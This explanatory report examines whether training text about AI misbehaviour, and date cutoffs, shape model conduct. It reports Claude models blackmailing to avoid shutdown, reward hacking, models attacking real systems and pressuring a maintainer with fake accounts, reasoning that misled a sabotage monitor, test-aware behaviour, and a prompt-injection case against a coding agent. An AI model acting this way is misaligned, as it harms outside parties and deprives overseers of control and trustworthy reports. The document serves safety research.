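
In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how models behave. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile robots and other intelligent beings. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

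The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option on the 2,671 questions based on articles, podcasts and similar sources. The last column gives results when the model had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

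| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with that instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped at first, but post-training reduced the benefit from 14 points to between 4 and 6. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so a difference that small might not appear if the training were repeated. Adding good examples had a much larger and more lasting effect.

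The good examples may have worked partly because they resembled the test, since Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about situations like the one in each of these questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, but the good examples still reduced harmful choices on those from 40% to 6% before post-training. The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions.

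After post-training, the model trained on examples of AI misconduct behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The result reversed when they added the bad examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. That model chose the harmful option 67% of the time before post-training and 45% after. If this holds for larger models, a developer who updates a nearly finished model with the latest news would be adding accounts of AI misconduct at the stage when they do the most harm.

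These results offer only indirect support for an April 2026 cutoff. The filter selected documents by topic, using terms such as "HAL 9000," the murderous computer in a 1968 film. A model with an April 2026 cutoff would still train on most of what the filter removed. The bad examples totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, probably far more than anyone will write about one incident.

The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that researchers should discuss newly imagined AI dangers in private, to keep the ideas out of training data. It concedes that a study it relies on needed "mountains of data" to get its largest effects, but small amounts can sometimes matter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents taught a model to respond to particular prompts in an unwanted way. Although those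 documents were written for that purpose, a few hundred reports might be enough to teach a model where other agents leave messages, even if they don't change its general character.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Anthropic has studied the same question in its commercial models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the model threatened to expose secrets like the affair in up to 96% of trials.

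Anthropic considered two main explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior, or the behavior might have come from pretraining and post-training might have failed to remove it. When the company ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling, which supported the second explanation.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, explains why post-training failed. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. When Claude had to use software tools on its own, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

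Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the character they wanted Claude to have, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar tests reduced harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

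Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic as blaming the threats on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This claim goes somewhat further than Anthropic's experiments support. Good stories about AI can improve a model's behavior even if bad ones didn't cause the threats, and Anthropic does not report training a model without the bad ones. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is more direct evidence, though it used much smaller models.

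Leaving out recent text would not have prevented the blackmail. The models in these experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail study, so they could not have copied the behavior from reports about that study. Kutasov and colleagues think the most likely source is science fiction, much of which is decades old.

### Reading about cheating, then being rewarded for it

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, combined the two influences that the author and the commenters disagreed about. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score in training, as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, where cheating earned the reward. They hoped that a model that saw cheating as harmless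 would not start misbehaving in other ways.

The documents changed what the model said about cheating but made its later behavior worse. Models that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on overall misalignment, while those with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Nearly every model with the documents was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than those without them.

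These results give some support to both sides. Reinforcement learning produced broader misconduct without any added documents, as the commenters would expect. But models that had read about the cheating methods learned to use them faster, which is close to what the author fears. The documents' approving tone may have contributed to this effect, though, and news reports about Hugging Face are mostly critical.

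It is unclear how long such documents influence a model. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of adding text about good AI behavior often did not survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents did survive. The later training may explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behavior, while Jose and Stastny rewarded cheating. Text about AI probably affects how a model behaves at first, but later rewards can strengthen or overwhelm that effect.

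### What models already know about themselves

To use a report about other AI agents, a model has to recognize that it is a similar system in a similar position. The Situational Awareness Dataset, published in 2024, was an early large test of such knowledge. Its more than 12,000 questions test, for example, whether a model can recognize its own writing, predict its own behavior and tell a test from real use. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) notes that the dataset also includes questions about models' training data.

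TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* tracks scores on a shorter version of the test. A GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored 61%, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85% in November 2025. All three models came out before April 2026, so the proposed cutoff would not remove anything they learned about themselves from text.

The age of the training text doesn't explain all of the improvement. Anthropic released three sizes of Claude 3 on the same day in March 2024, and they scored 54%, 61% and 67%. The larger models were probably trained on similar text but learned more from it or reasoned better. DeepSeek R1, released ten months later, scored only 56%.

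Some AI models could already recognize safety tests by 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often did so and understood the tests' purpose. Results on other kinds of self-knowledge are more mixed. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 models on more than 14,000 examples, including questions about social awareness. The best model beat the human average overall, but most models did markedly worse than people on questions about themselves and their own thinking.

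Tests by Pęzik and colleagues showed that models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs. Some may only be repeating a date they were given. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 repeated the date in its hidden instructions. Another user got the model to recall, without web search, news from a year after that date.

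A model's answer about the current year also depends more on post-training than on the bulk of its training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, for the current year in several ways. Before post-training, the average answers were 2011 and 2016, although the training text ran to 2023. After the first phase of post-training, both models consistently answered 2023. A developer who applies a cutoff only to pretraining may therefore have little control over what the model says about the date, which is a separate problem from whether it believes a later date.

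### What each approach costs

A date cutoff excludes more useful knowledge than the other options. A model limited to April 2026 would miss every later software update, security warning and scientific result, and the loss would grow each year. It would also miss later work on making AI safer, such as the findings Kutasov and colleagues published on May 8, 2026. The cutoff would also exclude new stories about well-behaved AI, unless developers made an exception for synthetic text.

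Web search would quickly undo much of the cutoff's effect. The proposal's author demonstrated this by asking Claude Fable 5.1 to read the latest news about the attack and predict the greatest danger of training on it. The model gave a detailed answer, even though its stated training cutoff falls before the attack became public. Reading a few articles may affect a model less than training on thousands, but an agent trying to avoid detection needs the information only while it is working.

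Removing only selected documents reduces a model's abilities much less. Tice and colleagues used a deliberately broad filter that removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the model's average score on seven ability tests fell only from 49% to 48%. Those tests did not measure knowledge of AI, which many legitimate users need. An older forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes removing even technical research on AI, so that models know less about how they work and the methods for controlling them. A model trained that way would be much less useful to safety researchers.

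Removing only the accounts of the Hugging Face incident would take away very little of a model's knowledge, but removing all of them would be hard. Searching for the company's name would return a great deal of ordinary technical writing, and might miss casual comments about the attack that don't mention it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers struggle to find every harmful document in large training datasets. A model may also be able to infer what was removed. In an interview summarized by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who proposed vintage models, describes how models can combine clues that each seem harmless and infer something much broader.

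Web search also restores missing facts, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave their filtered biology models the relevant abstracts. It is less clear whether search would bring back bad behavior. Tice and colleagues' filtered model may have behaved better because it had seen fewer bad examples, but they did not test how it behaved after reading such examples while working.

Adding examples of good conduct removes no knowledge that a model could later recover through web search. In the study by Tice and colleagues, it lowered average ability scores by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because the new documents disturbed a carefully chosen mix of text. Adding good examples also seems to make filtering less necessary. A model trained with both the filter and the good examples chose the harmful option 4% of the time before post-training, compared with 9% for one trained with the good examples alone,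 and the gap mostly disappeared after post-training.

Good examples don't protect a model from everything that happens later. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned. After largely eliminating the blackmail, Anthropic also published cases of agents altering records and hiding code changes in simulated work. One commenter on the cutoff proposal suggested a more specific remedy, training models on scenarios where an agent discovers other agents misbehaving and immediately reports them.

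### Nobody appears to have tested the cutoff

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the April 2026 cutoff, or any other, makes models behave better. The author acknowledges that the claim needs testing and suggests that AI companies train models with and without news of the Hugging Face attack, then compare how often the models misbehave, cheat and coordinate.

That experiment would measure the effect of removing one topic. Testing the cutoff would require a third model, trained without anything written after April 2026. If it behaved no better than the model that lacked only the news of the attack, developers would have no reason to give up everything else written since then. All three models would need the same reinforcement learning before the comparison, because the commenters expect the misconduct to arise during that stage. Researchers would also need to repeat the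 tests with web search on, since a difference that disappears after one search would be of little use in most real products.

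## Models that doubt the date: incidents and experiments

Web search can give a model facts from after its training cutoff, but the model may treat them as fake. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on November 18, 2025, and could not convince it that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of tricking it, then accepted the date and apologized once it could look up current information.

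In another case, Gemini 3 doubted the date even though its hidden instructions stated it correctly. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from the same month, describes what happened when its author, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit an issue. In its reasoning, the model called the task a "purely fictional scenario", partly because it took the stated date to be in the future and partly because it did not think OpenAI's GPT-5 existed. In a separate chat, the author had the model look for recent news and then asked whether it was being tested. In its reasoning, it denied that Gemini 3 existed.

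People share stories like these because they are strange, so the stories can't show how often models disbelieve the date. They are consistent with the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a model can repeat the year it is given and still write as though it were an earlier year.

### Where Gemini's date disbelief came from

Google DeepMind looked for the cause in Gemini's training. The candidates included supervised fine-tuning, the phase of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took two Gemini models that had finished only pretraining and gave them the fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the released versions on a range of safety tests, so most of the behavior must come from pretraining and fine-tuning together.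 The researchers don't extend this conclusion to other companies' models, and one reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may not be very effective.

A follow-up post in June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examined date disbelief directly. The test used 800 prompts asking a model to summarize documents dated 2026. A second model checked each response, including the reasoning, for doubt that the year was really 2026.

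The researchers started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned copies of it on different answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The prompts came from the post-training of Olmo 3, a model that doesn't have the problem. One copy learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another from the answers originally used for Olmo, which two Chinese models had written. Two more copies learned from answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

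The copy trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date, but the copy trained on Olmo's answers did not. The results for Kimi and GLM were similar, and each copy's score roughly followed that of the model that wrote its answers. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, doubt about the date rose steadily with Gemini's share.

All these copies had the same pretraining, so documents from 2026 were equally new to each of them. An old cutoff alone therefore doesn't make a model disbelieve the date. It may still be necessary, since a model trained on much text from 2026 would have little reason to doubt that 2026 had arrived. The experiment didn't test this because the cutoff was the same for every copy.

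### Why deleting the examples hardly helped

If the fine-tuning answers cause the problem, deleting the ones that teach it might fix it. The researchers found that either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts, and they tried several ways of handling those prompts.

| Answers used for the 734 prompts | Answers used for the other prompts | Date disbelief afterward |
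|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts were enough to teach date disbelief, and replacing those answers with Olmo's prevented it. But removing those prompts altogether made almost no difference. Google DeepMind suggests that date disbelief fits with the rest of Gemini's answers, so a model trained on them tends to acquire it even without the clearest examples. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model inferred a general character from the answers or learned from milder examples that the filter missed.

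Tice and colleagues found something similar with text about AI, where adding examples of good behavior had a larger and more lasting effect than removing most discussion of AI. Because the model needed examples of what to do in both cases, a developer who sets an early cutoff should include fine-tuning answers in which the model reads a document from after the cutoff, accepts its date and continues with the task.

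The developer also needs to check which model writes those answers, because a model that doubts the date can pass the habit on. The experiment did not trace where Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit.

The problem also appears in Google's smaller models, and perhaps in other companies' models. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reported a quick test of two models from Google's open Gemma family and one from the Chinese Qwen family. The reader, who gave no figures, found that the Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than the Qwen model did.

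### A security test on the real internet

When Gemini mistakes a newsletter for fiction, it mainly wastes some reasoning. The same kind of mistake was more serious in a series of cybersecurity tests at Anthropic.

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. Each model was trying to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

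In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The model used one of them to get into a security company's database.

Early in the run, the model had considered whether the internet might be real, and reasoned that publishing the package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It decided that the internet was simulated because it did not recognize the certificate authorities, the organizations that verify the identity of websites, and because the computers gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

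In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the company had told the models something false. It revised that view in a much longer analysis in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It described the behavior instead as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The company had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

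### Did the model lack the knowledge to recognize the real internet?

Out-of-date knowledge clearly played some part, since a model trained on more recent text might have recognized the certificate authorities and would have had less reason to find the date suspicious. The argument about the date also came up in another of the incidents, where an unreleased research model considered whether it was in a "future-dated" replica of the internet. In a later simulated test, a Claude model argued that the certificates would be dated 2025 on the real internet.

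Mythos 5 could recognize most of the evidence that the system was real when it was shown each piece separately. Anthropic gave the tool results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as probable signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

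The copies had the same weights and training cutoff as the model in the incident, so out-of-date knowledge can't explain the difference. However, 79% and 1% are not quite comparable. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas nobody asked the model during the run. The copies also saw each result without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. The gap therefore combines the effects of that statement, the model's own earlier reasoning and the researchers' question.

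Changes during the run help separate these influences. The researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. Over that time, the model had done more and more toward its plan, while its training, the date and the original instruction stayed the same.

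The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% of the time) than when they asked ordinary follow-up questions (13%). At least some of its stated confidence that nothing was real therefore seems to have depended on the apparent audience.

### Clearer evidence changed its words more than its actions

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it misunderstood its situation, better evidence should have stopped it. To test this, Anthropic returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan. They edited the preceding tool results to look more or less realistic, for example by changing the certificate information, and let the model continue many times.

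| Evidence shown to the model | Said the target might be real | Continued acting outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 11% | 45% |
| Clearer signs of the real internet | 88% | 45% |
| Clearer signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

The evidence greatly changed what the model said about the internet but hardly changed what it did. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless."

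Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet and not a replica made a clear difference. When the researchers added it, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

A recent training cutoff would at best have supplied evidence of the kind in the table's second row. A model that knew it was 2026 would have had one less reason to think it was in a simulation, but it could have found others. One accurate sentence in the instructions would probably have helped more. Anthropic thinks the model might have behaved differently if the instructions had said that it did have internet access.

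The unreleased research model's behavior depended much more on whether it believed the situation was real. It eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the company with an obviously fictional one, and rose to 100% when they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. For this model, a mistaken belief that the world was staged probably did contribute to the harm.

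### Comparing the incidents

The four incidents differ in an informative way, because only two of the models claimed to be in a simulated internet.

| Model | What it said about its targets | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| Unreleased research model | Part of a replica, until it recognized a real company | The model stopped |
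| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's site. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model was mistaken about permission, which a later training cutoff would not have corrected.

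The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. A fault in the test software prevented it from quitting, and it tried seven more times. It never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning. A model can therefore cause this kind of harm without doubting the date.

All four models had received the same false statement about internet access, so these cases can't show what would have happened without it. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, provides better evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, its normal practice at the time. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating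 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies did similar things, though less markedly.

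On this evidence, biased reasoning is the most important of the three explanations for Mythos 5's behavior. The false instruction made a simulation seem plausible, and out-of-date knowledge gave the model arguments for one, but neither explains why the model continued when those arguments failed.

### A habit learned from simulated tasks

Some of the bias may come from how Anthropic trains its models. Much of their reinforcement learning takes place on imitation websites and applications, where a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions, such as guessing passwords or making up card details, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The company suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

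This behavior did not become more common during training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic found no single cause, but it did find a partial remedy, which was to train the model on tasks it can't complete legitimately and reward it only for accepting failure. The company had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, compared with 2 for a version trained with more of these tasks.

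Both versions came from the same partly trained model, so they had the same pretraining. Later training changed the behavior without changing the pretraining cutoff, as with Gemini's disbelief about the date.

An early cutoff could still make a model's bias toward explaining away evidence more dangerous, because the model would encounter more things it does not recognize. If its knowledge ends three years ago, many new companies, software versions and security certificates will be unfamiliar, and it could treat any of them as proof that the world is staged.

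These excuses can also mislead monitoring systems. Anthropic ran the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor, another AI model that checks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Arguments about the date might mislead a monitor with an equally early cutoff even more, though nobody seems to have tested this.

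### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

A model that mistakes reality for a test behaves well in some cases, possibly because it expects someone to be checking. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites evidence from Anthropic that a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned being tested, and misbehaved more when researchers altered its internal activity to make such remarks less common.

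Gemini did not follow this pattern. The researchers tested it on three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically. In one set, a model has to prepare incomplete patient records for an audit and can pass by inventing the missing data. In another, it has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but can cheat by opening the file with the answer. The third is a version of the blackmail test Anthropic had used on Claude.

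Overall, Gemini's rate of unethical behavior was hardly lower when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial. It behaved better than usual when it thought someone was trying to trap it or test its ethics, but worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In one blackmail scenario, it reasoned that the details formed a "classic puzzle setup" and that blackmail was the solution.

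Gemini sometimes expressed both views in the same run. In one, it wrote "This is a classic AI ethics test", then manipulated the data anyway and praised the scenario as a clever puzzle.

Google DeepMind notes that these are correlations, so they don't prove that seeing a scenario as a puzzle caused the bad behavior. Some of the conduct is also easier to excuse if the scenario really was a puzzle, since a person may do things in a game that would be wrong in real life. But a model that readily treats serious situations as games could behave the same way when the situation is real.

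Doubting the date seems to lead models toward the more dangerous kind of suspicion, that what they are seeing isn't real. Gemini took the newsletter for fiction and Mythos 5 took the internet for a simulation, but neither concluded that someone was testing its ethics.

Anthropic's later tests show a similar association. In September, Anthropic reported on a simulated version of the security exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run the researchers reviewed, the model had written that something was fake. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment as fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the computer systems as real and the people it encountered as bots or actors.

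The models in these tests were correct to think they were in a simulation. A model that behaves badly only in simulations is much less concerning than one that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is in one. The tests can't distinguish the two, but the July incident shows that Mythos 5, at least, could mistake the real world for a simulation.

Better results from newer models are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The improvement may come from better training, or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

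That recognition is becoming more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to the post, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Gemini's results suggest that awareness could improve behavior on some tests and worsen it on others, in which case a single average would not be very informative.

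### When the stated year changes what a model does

A model can also accept the year it is given and behave differently because of it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, using the *Terminator* films. The Terminator is a killer in the first film, released in 1984, but a similar machine protects people in the second. The researchers trained a model on the protector's benevolent goals. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals instead.

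A developer who inspected the training examples would have found only good behavior. The model had apparently identified the character from its goals, then used what it had already learned about the films to work out that the character would behave badly in a different year, 1984.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Old post-training material could have a similar effect on a model with an early cutoff, even if its instructions include the correct date.

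The results from Betley and colleagues show that a model can behave well under one stated date and badly under another. The researchers designed their training to produce this difference, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models contain hidden reactions to particular years. Differences in behavior between dates matter more for a model with an early cutoff, because people will mostly use it in years that its training text doesn't cover. Its developer would need to run the safety tests with those years in the instructions and with realistic documents from after the cutoff.

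## Delays already in use, and what they cost

Most of the recency limits considered so far exist only as proposals or experiments. Software companies already use a few delays with AI agents, but mainly to protect the agent and the computer it works on from newly published hostile material, such as instructions the agent might obey or programs it might run. A delay gives other people time to find this material before the agent reads or installs it.

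### Searching a stored copy of the web

The danger in web pages is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into text that an AI agent will read. A page about a common software error might include a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords somewhere. The model receives the page in the same input as the user's request and may follow the instructions in both. Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate, which showed that a crafted page could make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run an attacker's code on a Windows computer.

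With its default settings, Codex handles a search as follows:

1. The model writes a query.
2. The search tool looks it up in an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, without opening any live page.
3. The tool places the stored results in the model's input.
4. The model reads them and continues its task.

An attacker therefore has to get a page into the index before the agent searches for it, and can't rewrite the page once the agent has started work. OpenAI says the index reduces exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but still warns users to treat the results as untrusted.

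That warning is justified, because a page that someone planted last month may be in the index with its hidden instructions intact. OpenAI's documentation gives no minimum age for stored pages, so there is no guaranteed time for someone to discover those instructions. Search also switches to live pages by default when a user gives Codex full access to the computer, which is when planted instructions could do the most damage.

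In June 2026, OpenAI added an "indexed" mode. According to Vaughan, searches in this mode run live and return current snippets, but the agent can open only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. This makes $R$ in the earlier formula, the date of the newest document that retrieval can return, today's date. Since the new mode drops the recency limit but still restricts which pages the agent can open, limiting the age of pages was probably never the main purpose. Snippets can still contain planted instructions.

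### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a similar-sounding rule that protects against private data going out rather than instructions coming in. To open a page, an agent sends the page's URL to the website, which usually records it. An attacker can trick an agent into adding private data, such as the user's email address, to the end of a URL on the attacker's site. The attacker can then read the data in the site's records, even if the model never mentions it in the conversation.

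Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded exactly that address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain the user's data, and the agent opens it. If not, the agent tries another website, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors to an untrusted one.

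This rule hardly limits recency. A newspaper's front page keeps the same address while its contents change, so the agent would see the latest version. As a side effect, an article published a minute ago might fail the check until the crawler finds it. OpenAI also says the rule does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

### Waiting periods for software packages

Waiting periods for software packages are much closer to a recency limit, because they set a minimum age for the versions a project installs. Most programs rely on packages that other people published on a public registry. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious new version, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices.

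In November 2025, the open-source developer William Woodruff argued that everyone should wait before installing new versions of software packages. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) summarizes his evidence. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the malicious version was available for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have prevented most of the attacks from reaching users. Woodruff accepts that waiting won't stop every attacker, but says it stops most of the highly visible attacks that affect many people (quoted in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison, 2025).

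With only ten cases, a 95% interval for the share of attacks that last less than a week would run from about 49% to 94%, even if the cases were a random sample. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest windows, so the true share is probably lower. A backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils was available for about five weeks in 2024, longer than most people would be willing to wait. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubted that waiting was a real solution to malicious packages and accepted only that it was easy.

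More recent attacks mostly fit Woodruff's argument. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes three attacks in less than two weeks in 2026. In two of them, attackers published malicious versions of axios, one of the most popular JavaScript packages, and LiteLLM, a Python package. Those versions were gone within hours, so waiting to install them would probably have prevented any harm.

In the third attack, on the security scanner Trivy, the attackers instead changed existing version labels to point to malicious code. No new version appeared, so a rule about the age of versions would not have delayed the malicious code.

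A delay rule can also fail if it uses the wrong date. Nesbitt found that, for one type of package, the update service Dependabot measures a version's age from when the developer last changed the code, not from when the version came out. Code that sat unreleased for 100 days and came out yesterday would pass a seven-day check. Misdated web pages cause the same problem for date-filtered search.

### Which tools can wait

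Between September 2025 and February 2026, five JavaScript package managers added a waiting period for new releases, and the three main Python installers now have one too. Some accept either a fixed date or a rolling delay. A fixed date makes an installation repeatable, because the same command selects the same versions six months later. The rolling delay is the security measure, because it always excludes the newest releases. The table lists some of the settings Nesbitt describes.

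| Tool | Wait | On by default? | What can skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot (proposes updates for a project) | 3 days | Yes | Security updates |
| Visual Studio Code (automatic updates to editor extensions) | 2 hours | Yes | Manual updates, new installations, trusted publishers |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Chosen by the user | No | Packages on the user's list |
| Bundler (Ruby packages) | Chosen by the user | No | Versions a project has already locked |
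| Hex (Elixir packages) | Chosen by the user | No | Packages whose current version has a security warning |

Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* notes that a package manager's cooldown feature has no effect until someone turns it on. This is harder for an organization that uses several programming languages, because the setting goes by at least fourteen names. Nesbitt found no discussion of the feature for Maven or Gradle, which are widely used with Java.

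An operator who wants to restrict a coding agent has to cover every tool the agent can run. Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates Dependabot proposes, so an agent can still install a ten-minute-old version from the command line. Setting the delay at the package server is more reliable. The community-run Ruby server gem.coop, for example, offers a version of its index that holds new packages back for 48 hours, whichever tool requests them. The operator would also have to block the agent's access to any other server.

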